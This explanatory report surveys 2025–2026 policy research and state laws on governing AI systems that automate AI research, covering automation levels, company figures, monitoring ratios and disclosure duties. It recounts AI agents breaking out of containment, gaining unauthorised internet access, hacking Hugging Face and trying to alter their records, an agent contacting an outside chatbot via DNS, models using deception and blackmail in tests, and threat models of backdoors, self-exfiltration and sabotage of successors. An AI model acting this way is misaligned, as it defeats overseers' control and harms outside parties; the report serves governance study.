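# Policy research on governing automated AI research and development, 2025 to 2026

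## What automated AI research is and why policy researchers took it up

Automated AI research and development is the use of AI systems to speed up the work of building better AI systems. The term covers uses as small as a programmer accepting a line of code that a chatbot suggests. At the other extreme is full automation, in which AI systems do all of the work, from choosing the research question to producing the finished model. If the resulting systems then design and develop their own successors, and those successors do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

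Computer scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades. Policy researchers took up the subject in 2025, when frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) were already using their models to help build the next ones and governments had no reliable way of knowing how much. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), grew out of a July 2025 workshop there and records deep disagreement about where this leads. Some observers see only an extension of ordinary software tools, but CSET concluded that the extreme scenarios were plausible enough to prepare for.

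### What there is to automate

CSET defines AI research and development as any scientific or engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. For example, a researcher might have an idea for making a model better at mathematics, suspecting that a different ordering of the training data would help. To run the experiment, engineers write the code, build the dataset, train one small model on each ordering, watch both runs for bugs and hardware faults, and compare the scores. Somebody then has to judge whether any gain is real and would survive in a far larger model. Somebody more senior sets the direction of the research by deciding beforehand that mathematics deserves staff and chips that quarter.

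Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers which parts of their work could be automated. They rated coding, debugging and monitoring training runs among the easiest to automate, and setting research direction and analysing results among the hardest. The two most optimistic thought that within five years AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves) would write and run experiments from a plain-language description.

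Something close to that took about two years at the leading companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that staff at the leading companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. AI systems still can't do all of the easier research work. GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. But AI systems have begun to do some of the harder work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. The paper uses "handoff" to mean delegating research work, review and decisions to AI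 agents inside a company.

Partial automation speeds research up by less than one might expect. Suppose coding and experiments take 80 percent of a project's time, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project then needs 28 percent of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even with infinitely fast coding and experiments, the speed-up would be only 5, because people do the remaining fifth at the old pace. This is Amdahl's law, a result from the early days of parallel computing. Human code review is now the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The more of the process a company automates, the more each remaining human step slows it down. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research expect competition to push companies into automating those steps too.

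### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a common scale for the automation of AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The title refers to O\*NET, a database of American occupations and the tasks in them. The paper divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI systems automate it. Anthropic later adopted the scale and labeled its levels AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level.

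The right-hand column below applies the scale to one job on Epoch AI's list, keeping a training run healthy. During a training run, which can last three months or more, a model learns from data on a large cluster of chips. The examples are illustrations, not ratings of any company's practice.

| Level | Role of AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer notices that the run has stopped improving and finds the faulty chip herself. |
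| AL1 | Marginal: lookups, brainstorming, polishing text | She asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means. |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model writes a script to search the logs. She checks the script and makes the diagnosis. |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | A model searches the logs, lists likely causes and writes a repair for the one she picks. She fits the repair into the run. |
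| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks a model to get the run going again. It diagnoses, repairs and tests; she approves the restart. |
| AL5 | Autonomous, with little or no human involvement | A model detects the fault unprompted, tests a repair and restarts the run. |

AL4 work begins with a human request and ends with human approval, while AL5 work requires neither. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and acknowledges that future systems might make progress by routes unlike current human research, which a list of today's tasks would miss.

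### How far automation has gone

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. In September 2026 it announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means AL4. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Anthropic counts code separately, and by November Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits in January 2025.

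OpenAI instead reports that in November 2026 its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, a figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Google, in a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, gives no figure but says it uses AI in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", as well as in technical design and research ideas, to varying degrees.

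Accounts differ on when the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work led by Claude began its rise to 26 percent. Chan and colleagues start at 1 percent in March 2026, while Pistillo and colleagues, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give less than 1 percent in February. All four sources draw on the same Anthropic publication, so February is the better-supported starting point. Both figures could be right, since a share just below 1 percent in February could well have reached 1 percent in March. Either way, the rise took about half a year.

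These public figures come from the companies themselves and are not enough to rank OpenAI against Anthropic. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. The share of code also depends on what one counts. For June 2026, The Decoder puts the share at over 80 percent for Anthropic's production code, and over 90 percent when scripts and experiments are included. OpenAI's ratio rises whenever the company runs more agents, whether or not they achieve anything. OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of tasks, but it publishes success rates for each category, not automation levels.

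It is also easy to read too much into "leads". In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26 percent to mean that AI agents are increasingly making high-level decisions, including those about safety assessments and deployment. The scale does not support that interpretation, because at AL4 a person still corrects the work and approves the result. Later in the paper, they also write that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control. An average can also understate AI's role, since a low overall share could hide one line of research in which AI already leads every task.

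### Why outsiders see so little

Nearly all automated AI research happens through internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public, so the most capable research system at a given moment may well be one that no customer has used. They have an incentive to do this because they can use a better model in their research almost at once, whereas a better chip takes years to manufacture.

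The usual public sources of information about AI cover little of this. The safety reports that companies publish with new models do not cover how the companies organise their research or how much of it AI agents carry out. Public benchmarks test what a model can do on set tasks. Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. CSET described the evidence that does become public as "patchy, voluntary releases".

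Companies have reasons to keep quiet about how fast their research is moving, some of them legitimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in November 2026 that the company had blacked out much of an outside assessment of its research speed because the details were commercially sensitive and might also give competitors a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. The concern about competitors complicates policy. If knowing how to accelerate research is itself dangerous, full publication is the wrong remedy, and confidential disclosure to a government or an auditor may be better.

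### Two routes to risk

Most of the policy reports raise the same two concerns, that people will understand and oversee less of the research and that society will have less time to respond to what the research produces.

Oversight weakens when people no longer do the work themselves, because they have fewer chances to notice problems and in time lose the expertise to recognise them. They come to rely on other AI systems to check the work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and human reviewers see about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's flagging rate (one to two transcripts in a thousand) that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, so a person reads about one in every one to two million. This ratio alone does not prove that oversight is failing, since the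 monitors are meant to pick out the few transcripts worth reading, but it does mean that safety depends on the monitors not missing serious problems.

Researchers fear that a misaligned agent, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could use its role in the research process to tamper with the training or testing of the next model. That model would then have the same fault and be more capable. This could eventually lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A milder, related failure has already occurred. OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The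 case shows that containment can fail inside a company, but it leaves open whether agents would sabotage research, because these agents were taking tests rather than training a successor.

The worry about time further assumes that automation makes AI progress much faster. The strong version of this assumption is an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Experts disagree about how likely that is. If it happened, the consequences would depend heavily on which activities sped up and which did not. Chan and colleagues illustrate this by comparing cyberattacks with epidemics. Cyberattack and defence could accelerate together because both are digital. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each person. Chan and colleagues argue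 for preparing in advance because legislatures and regulators would also be slow to respond.

They acknowledge, against their own case, that AI could speed up safety research too, and that physical experiments and supply chains might hold back new technology even if software advanced quickly. They add a third danger, that whoever controls the fastest systems could escape the ordinary checks on power.

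The concern about oversight applies even if AI progress never accelerates, because a company could still hand its research to agents it does not understand. People who think an intelligence explosion is far-fetched therefore still have a reason to want to know what AI systems are doing inside the laboratories.

### Transparency, incident reporting and access

Proposals for finding out about automated AI research fall into three groups. One is transparency measures, which are duties or practices of regularly publishing information or giving it to government. The information often consists of indicators, which are measurable signs of how far AI research is automated or how fast it is moving. Anthropic's September publication is a voluntary example. Besides the automation index, it included figures on how the company monitors its agents and on the share of its research computing power that went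 to safety work, about 6 percent in one sample week of July. The company says it will keep publishing such measurements, but it chose them itself and can stop because it has no legal duty to continue.

Incident reporting means notifying an authority, within a set time, that something dangerous has happened or come to light. In a case from September 2026 that might qualify, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and it took another two and a half hours to shut the run down. The public knows this because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A reporting duty would remove that choice, but it would not help with incidents the company failed to notice.

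Access measures let outside evaluators, auditors or officials examine a company's internal models or records, or interview its staff. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an external review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. For a further assessment, published in November, Anthropic gave METR's researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models and let them interview staff. Such access provides much stronger evidence than a company's own announcement, but it still came on Anthropic's terms. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most of the decisive evidence was missing from the public version. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was also dropped midway through the assessment.

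None of these measures limits what a company may do. Some reports also propose red lines, which forbid a capability or practice once a stated threshold is reached, or pacing, which deliberately limits the speed of automated development. Either would be hard to enforce without the information that the first three measures provide, because a regulator could not tell whether a company had crossed a threshold or was moving faster than allowed.

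## The first reports, April to July 2025

Scientists from China and the West had agreed on a red line for automated AI research before the first policy reports appeared. They did so in Beijing in March 2024, at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, lists Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the attendees. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the same account.

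According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. The ban also covers AI systems creating new ones that are equally or more capable. The scientists proposed this red line to governments for international coordination, along with others on matters such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

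It is hard to say what counts as approval. Companies were already using models to write code and to grade the answers from which other models learned. The line allowed this because people arranged the work and signed it off. It clearly ruled out a system that trained its own successor with nobody involved. Most of what companies have done since falls between these two cases. On the automation scale described above, AL4 work ends with a person's approval, so the 26 percent of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August 2026 would not cross the line even if the people approving it understood very little of it. The word "able" makes the line stricter in another respect, because a model capable of improving itself unaided would cross it even while its developer kept a person in charge of every step.

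IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show domestic authorities that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross such lines. Because this covers development as well as deployment, it applies even to a model that never leaves the company. The scientists also wanted an international body that could eventually set standards, and they suggested making market access conditional on compliance. The policy reports of 2025 were mostly more modest and began with what a company could do internally and whom it should tell.

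### Minimum safeguards for automated research

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the red line into instructions a company could follow in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They observed that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear" and that few people had analysed how autonomous AI research becomes dangerous. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Some of its authors worked for the Safe AI Forum and others for Chinese institutions, including Fudan University in Shanghai, so it continued the Beijing discussion among members of the same circle.

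The first reports covered risks that follow from handing AI research over to AI systems. Developers may stop understanding the systems they build. Agents with access to large amounts of computing power may use it for unauthorised purposes. Fast research may produce a dangerous capability before any government knows about it, and somebody may steal the software that produced it.

Clymer and colleagues proposed four safeguards. Three apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. The other, on security, applies once AI systems could rapidly and autonomously improve themselves until they had catastrophic capabilities.

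Even after agents significantly automate the work, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their systems, test them and establish that they are safe. If one agent selected the training data for a new model and another wrote its safety tests, someone on the staff should be able to explain what went into the data and why the tests would expose a dangerous model. This is the closest the paper comes to a working definition of meaningful approval, since a person who can give that explanation knows what they are approving. Whether a company meets the standard is a matter of judgement. Anthropic could argue that automated monitors give its staff the understanding they need, while a critic could answer that people there read roughly one agent transcript in a million or more.

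Under the same condition, developers should have tools to detect agents that egregiously misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run or doing weapons research. A company would keep track of what runs on its chips and which person or agent started it. The word "egregiously" excludes lesser misuse, such as an agent spending a few hours of chip time on a pointless experiment. The wording also looks narrow in hindsight, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 while running tests that OpenAI had set them, and a monitor that checked only for unauthorised training runs would probably have missed the break-in.

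Developers should also rapidly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk created or increased by capabilities developed through automated research. If a company's agents found a training method that made the next model much better at designing pathogens, the company would report it immediately, whether or not it planned to release the model. This is a form of incident reporting, but it covers discoveries even when nothing has gone wrong yet. A Chinese developer would tell Beijing and an American developer would tell Washington, and neither government would have to inform the other. That makes the measure easier for rivals to accept, but it also means a government could learn of a danger to everyone and keep it secret.

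Security has its own, later condition because stealing software capable of rapid self-improvement would give a thief more than stealing an ordinary model would. The thief would also get whatever the software can turn into, including capabilities that the original developer had decided not to build. Clymer and colleagues therefore want protection strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems themselves from taking a company's critical software.

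The paper calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and offers indicators for judging how close a company is to them. This distinction matters in practice because strong security can take years to build, and a company that waited until its systems could improve themselves before hiring security staff would be far too late. But it also weakens the proposal as a rule, because if crossing a threshold triggers nothing, nobody can show that a company should have acted on a given day and failed to.

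### Apollo Research on internal deployment

Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) on 17 April 2025 and presented it as the first study of its kind. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues asked where companies were using their most advanced AI systems, while Clymer and colleagues asked how much of the research AI systems were doing. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues concluded that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally, and that almost no governance applied to that use.

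The reports argued that the same model is more dangerous inside a company than outside. An internal model may have privileged access to the company's infrastructure and fewer safeguards than the public version, and staff may give it complex operational work. A customer who asks a chatbot for help with code gets text back, whereas an agent inside the company may be able to change the code that trains the next model.

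Two scenarios worried them most. The first is the loss of control described above, which begins when a company puts a misaligned system to work on its own research. This is close to the danger behind the Beijing red line. In the second, which does not require a misaligned system, a company automates its research so successfully that it pulls far ahead of everyone else, and its leaders acquire power that no outside institution has noticed or can restrain. Outsiders have usually followed AI progress through new products, but a company whose agents do the research may have little reason to release any.

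Stix and colleagues recommended five layers of protection, so that if one failed, another might still work. The layers would apply roughly as follows to a company that has just finished a model and wants its agents to prepare the next training run.

Before the agents start, the company consults its frontier safety policy, which sets out the precautions that different dangerous capabilities require. Stix and colleagues want these policies to cover internal use and, in particular, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's. The company then applies an internal usage policy, which sets out who may use the model and for what. It might let agents propose changes to the training code but allow only senior engineers to adopt them. Neither step requires the company to inform anyone outside it.

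Stix and colleagues also recommend that the company enforce these rules through a team that handles internal deployment day to day and a board that oversees it. To give agents wider permissions, the team would have to justify the change to people who were not trying to finish the training run.

Under what they call targeted transparency, the company chooses what to share according to who is receiving it, so that a government can learn things about an internal model that would be unwise to publish. This would address Anthropic's later objection to publishing details of its research speed. The outermost layer is a disaster plan, prepared with government, in case everything else fails. The plan depends on the earlier transparency, because officials can do little if they first learn that the model exists on the day it escapes control.

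Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but several of these could fail for the same reason. The company writes the safety and usage policies, appoints the team and presumably chooses the board, so an executive who feared losing a race could quickly weaken all of them. Only the layers that involve a government would let someone outside the company object, and the company would largely decide what that person knew.

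Stix and colleagues also reviewed existing law and practice in other sectors. They acknowledged that public evidence about internal deployment was scarce and offered their scenarios as illustrations. Apollo had far more company data when it returned to the subject in its 2026 paper on handoff.

### Theft, sabotage and the case for government

In July 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*. The report addressed the US government as well as the industry. Ashwin Acharya, an independent researcher, and Oscar Delaney, a research assistant at the institute, wrote it. In August, the two made the same case to general readers in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published in AI Frontiers.

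The first reports began with the gap between the models companies have and the models the public can use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which the public would not get for months. The gap persisted. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

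Unreleased models are tempting targets for states that want to catch up with the leading company, because stealing a released model would give them roughly what customers already have. Acharya and Delaney pointed out that training runs were approaching $1 billion in cost and required chips that the United States was trying to keep from its adversaries, which could make stealing a finished model much more attractive than building one.

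They doubted that companies could prevent it. In 2024, the research organisation RAND had published a scale of five security levels for AI companies. The lowest is enough to deter hobby hackers, and the highest should withstand the most capable attackers in the world. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2. The breaches listed in the article include a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. The article does not report that anyone copied a model in either case. The incidents do show that a lone hacker and a careless official could compromise a company's security, and a foreign intelligence service would be harder to stop.

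An attacker might also corrupt the model rather than steal it. In 2023, researchers showed that an attacker could manipulate a model's output with as few as 100 poisoned training examples. In 2024, other researchers built models that passed every safety test and then misbehaved under specific conditions.

Acharya and Delaney expected that future models might do similar damage without an attacker. Their report describes models that run unauthorised copies of themselves on company servers, leak their own code outside the company, or sabotage their successors. The evidence for this threat was weaker. They cite an Anthropic test of 16 leading models, all of which used deception or even blackmail when it helped them achieve their goals. Anthropic had designed the situations to see whether models could behave this way under pressure, so the results are weak evidence of how often they would do so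 in ordinary research work.

The article argued that automated research would make every other risk worse. Anyone who stole a model capable of AI research would gain a tireless researcher, and a saboteur could use a current model to compromise future ones. Companies would also have even less reason to release their best systems. At the time, METR estimated that GPT-5 had about a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours. It had also found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. On that basis, the article called increasingly automated AI research "a realistic forecast for the next few years". About a year later, Anthropic reported that AI systems collaborated on, or led, more than 90 percent of its AI research.

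Acharya and Delaney gave several reasons why leaving security to companies would not work, even though companies do not want their models stolen either. Protection at the highest RAND level would be prohibitively expensive for any single company, and isolating networks from the internet slows research and puts off talented staff. Some security work, such as fixing bugs in widely used free software, benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. A company that waits for a serious breach before investing may also be too late, because it has to check every hardware component and software supplier.

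They therefore wanted the US government to require companies to disclose more about their most capable internal systems, including how they use them and plan to protect them. They also proposed expanding the role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI was already testing models before release under voluntary agreements, and they suggested it start earlier in development. In return, the government could share intelligence about attackers, stage mock attacks like those a hostile state might attempt, and help companies reach the highest security level. People in key posts might need security clearances.

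One of their ideas is to use the delay before a model's release to strengthen defenses. A company whose model finds software flaws better than anything on the market can let cybersecurity firms use it first, so that they can repair the flaws before attackers have anything as good. Companies were doing much the same by 2026. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, describes such staged access as a new industry norm and cites OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program as an example. The delay works well for dangers that begin when the public gets a model, but it can make the dangers of automated research worse, because the model has longer to work on its successor inside the company.

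Acharya and Delaney also argued that regulation would be in the industry's interest. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, they wrote, led to rules so strict that construction of new American nuclear plants stalled until 2013. They suggested that modest AI standards, adopted early and tightened as models improve, might prevent a similar backlash. But Chernobyl was a Soviet plant, and no American standard would have prevented the accident. American AI companies would likewise need foreign companies to be careful, and a policy for winning a race against those companies does little to encourage that.

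### Whom the reports addressed and what government would learn

The three groups overlapped a good deal on what could go wrong. Their proposals would have given governments quite different information.

| Work | Main audience | What government would learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Frontier developers in any country | Potentially catastrophic risks from automated research, soon after the company finds them | Expert discussion at one workshop |
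| Stix and colleagues | Frontier companies | Selected information on internal deployment, and enough to prepare for disaster | Scenarios, existing law, practice in other sectors |
| Acharya and Delaney | Companies and the US government | Internal capabilities, how companies use and protect them, results of earlier testing | Known breaches, published experiments, capability trends |

Under Clymer and colleagues' proposal, a company reports to the government when it finds something alarming. A long silence could mean that all is well, that the company has missed the danger or that it has decided not to report it, and officials could not tell which. Acharya and Delaney's regular disclosures would give officials information to help them interpret the silence. But a disclosure can be months old when a dangerous capability appears, so a government would want both kinds of report.

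They also disagreed about China, though without responding to one another. Clymer and colleagues wrote with Chinese scientists and addressed developers everywhere. Acharya and Delaney saw China chiefly as a likely thief. If it obtained an automated researcher, they thought, its energy supply and willingness to build could overturn the balance of power. Yet both groups asked American companies to guard their models closely. Better security protects an American lead and keeps a dangerous system away from people who might use it recklessly, so people who disagree about the rivalry can still support it.

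None of the reports had data from inside a company on how much research AI systems were doing, so they relied on what companies had let slip and on what models did in experiments. The central claim, that important risks can arise before release, has held up better than one would expect from such thin evidence. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, harmed another company and involved no product launch. Secret concentration of power remains a conjecture, and the secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to confirm.

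Acharya and Delaney stated the principle most plainly. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens has to follow safety rules even if it sells nothing, because people outside can get hurt. Also, if a government's rules begin only when a company releases a model, the company can avoid them by keeping its best models to itself, which automated research already gives it a reason to do. But companies also keep models inside to test them, a practice the article supports, and heavy duties on every internal experiment could burden work that makes models safer. This supports Acharya and Delaney's proposal to reserve the duties for the most capable systems and apply little oversight to basic ones.

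### Voluntary action and unclear terms

The obvious weakness of these early proposals is that they depended heavily on companies choosing to follow them. Clymer and colleagues said what developers should do but gave nobody the power to make them do it. Stix and colleagues left government intervention outside the scope of their work and described their recommendations as a first blueprint. That scope was reasonable for a primer. Hardly anyone outside the companies knew how internal deployment worked, so a detailed statute might have written the wrong definitions into law, while a company could adopt a usage policy within a week.

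It is less convincing as a lasting arrangement. The companies under the most pressure to automate quickly have the strongest reasons to skip a safeguard that slows them down. Acharya and Delaney's reasons for distrusting the market on security apply equally to an internal oversight board. Later experience has suggested the same. In a statement about a panel discussion of AI agents that had escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and greater visibility into internal deployments.

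Voluntary schemes can also begin too late. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, lets federal agencies test powerful new models for up to 30 days before their developers plan to release them to other trusted partners. Companies may decline. Even if they all agreed, the testing would never cover a model that a company built solely for its own research, because the period is counted back from a planned release. The 2025 reports had already described this gap.

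The proposals' other weakness is their wording, which would become a problem if they were compulsory. A company that follows a guideline in good faith can work out what "significantly automate" means, but one facing a penalty will look for the reading that suits it. *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda*, a November 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that without measurable definitions, companies can reinterpret the red lines they drew for themselves to allow the next model.

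Human approval is the hardest of these terms to define. If an agent proposes a new way to train a model and submits 400 pages of results, one engineer might spend a week reproducing the main experiment before approving, while another might read the agent's summary and approve in ten minutes. Both have given explicit human approval, but only the first could have caught a serious error. A regulator could require companies to record who approved what, which results the approver examined and whether the approver was free to refuse. Such records would expose the ten-minute approval, but they would not prove that the first engineer understood the results. Fewer people will be able to understand such results as agents' work gets harder.

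Clymer and colleagues had named the missing criteria as a problem at the outset, and they offered minimum safeguards for a company to adopt in the meantime. Acharya and Delaney avoided the term "meaningful approval" by asking for something simpler to enforce. A government can tell whether a company has handed over a description of its internal models without first deciding what meaningful approval is. They thought the burden on industry need not be large, and noted that at least one leading AI company had called for mandatory disclosure.

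## What the first frontier AI laws require on internal use

Companies in the United States became legally required to disclose information about their internal models on 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and a European Union code of practice partly overlaps with it. All of these rules address catastrophic risk from models that companies use internally, but none requires a company to disclose how much of its AI research is done by AI systems.

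### California

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

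Revenue is an odd test for this purpose, because a company that kept its best models to itself and sold nothing could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on automated research and stay below the threshold. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the act's fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

Every large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The act leaves the quality of these measures to the company. A bill analysis for state legislators, the California Assembly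 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls this a "very light-touch approach". A company with a weak review process could comply by describing it honestly and carrying it out.

The act also requires a company to publish a report on each new model, but only when the company deploys the model by making it available to a third party. A company that keeps a model internal doesn't have to publish a report on it. Lending a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deployment, so that doesn't require a report either.

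Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The company can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. Only officials who need the information may see the summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law.

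This comes close in form to the regular disclosure that Acharya and Delaney wanted, but it may tell officials very little. The act doesn't list anything that a summary must contain. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

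- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

If a company's agents took over all of its research and halved the time between models, while doing exactly as they were told, the definition would not cover that change. The company could therefore leave it out of its summary and still be truthful.

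The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed even this requirement, telling legislators that quarterly reporting was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries. The concern about theft has some merit, since Acharya and Delaney doubted that even the companies could keep out a capable state. But a short summary is far less useful to a thief than a model would be, and the company decides how much detail to include.

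Companies must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The business groups objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the act lets it amend its report later.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who matter more for internal models because customers don't use these models and so can't notice their faults. A company may not silence or punish a covered employee who warns the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

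The act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed agents approving one another's work would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. The act does not protect contractors, which excludes external testers and auditors, according to the committee's analysis.

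The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. One such fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final amendment added a requirement for quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, to match California's.

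The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. Its deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, is much shorter than California's. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to delay reporting by putting off a formal conclusion.

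New York also gives its officials more control over the summaries. A company that wants a schedule other than quarterly needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's act expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention summaries of internal risk. A warning in a quarterly summary to California might therefore never reach the federal government, which Clymer and colleagues wanted companies to inform.

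The New York act is weaker in other ways. It has no whistleblower protection of its own and requires no audits. It also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A company could try to avoid the act by keeping an internal research model out of its New York offices and data centres.

Illinois went further on outside checking by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The act also has rules on the auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

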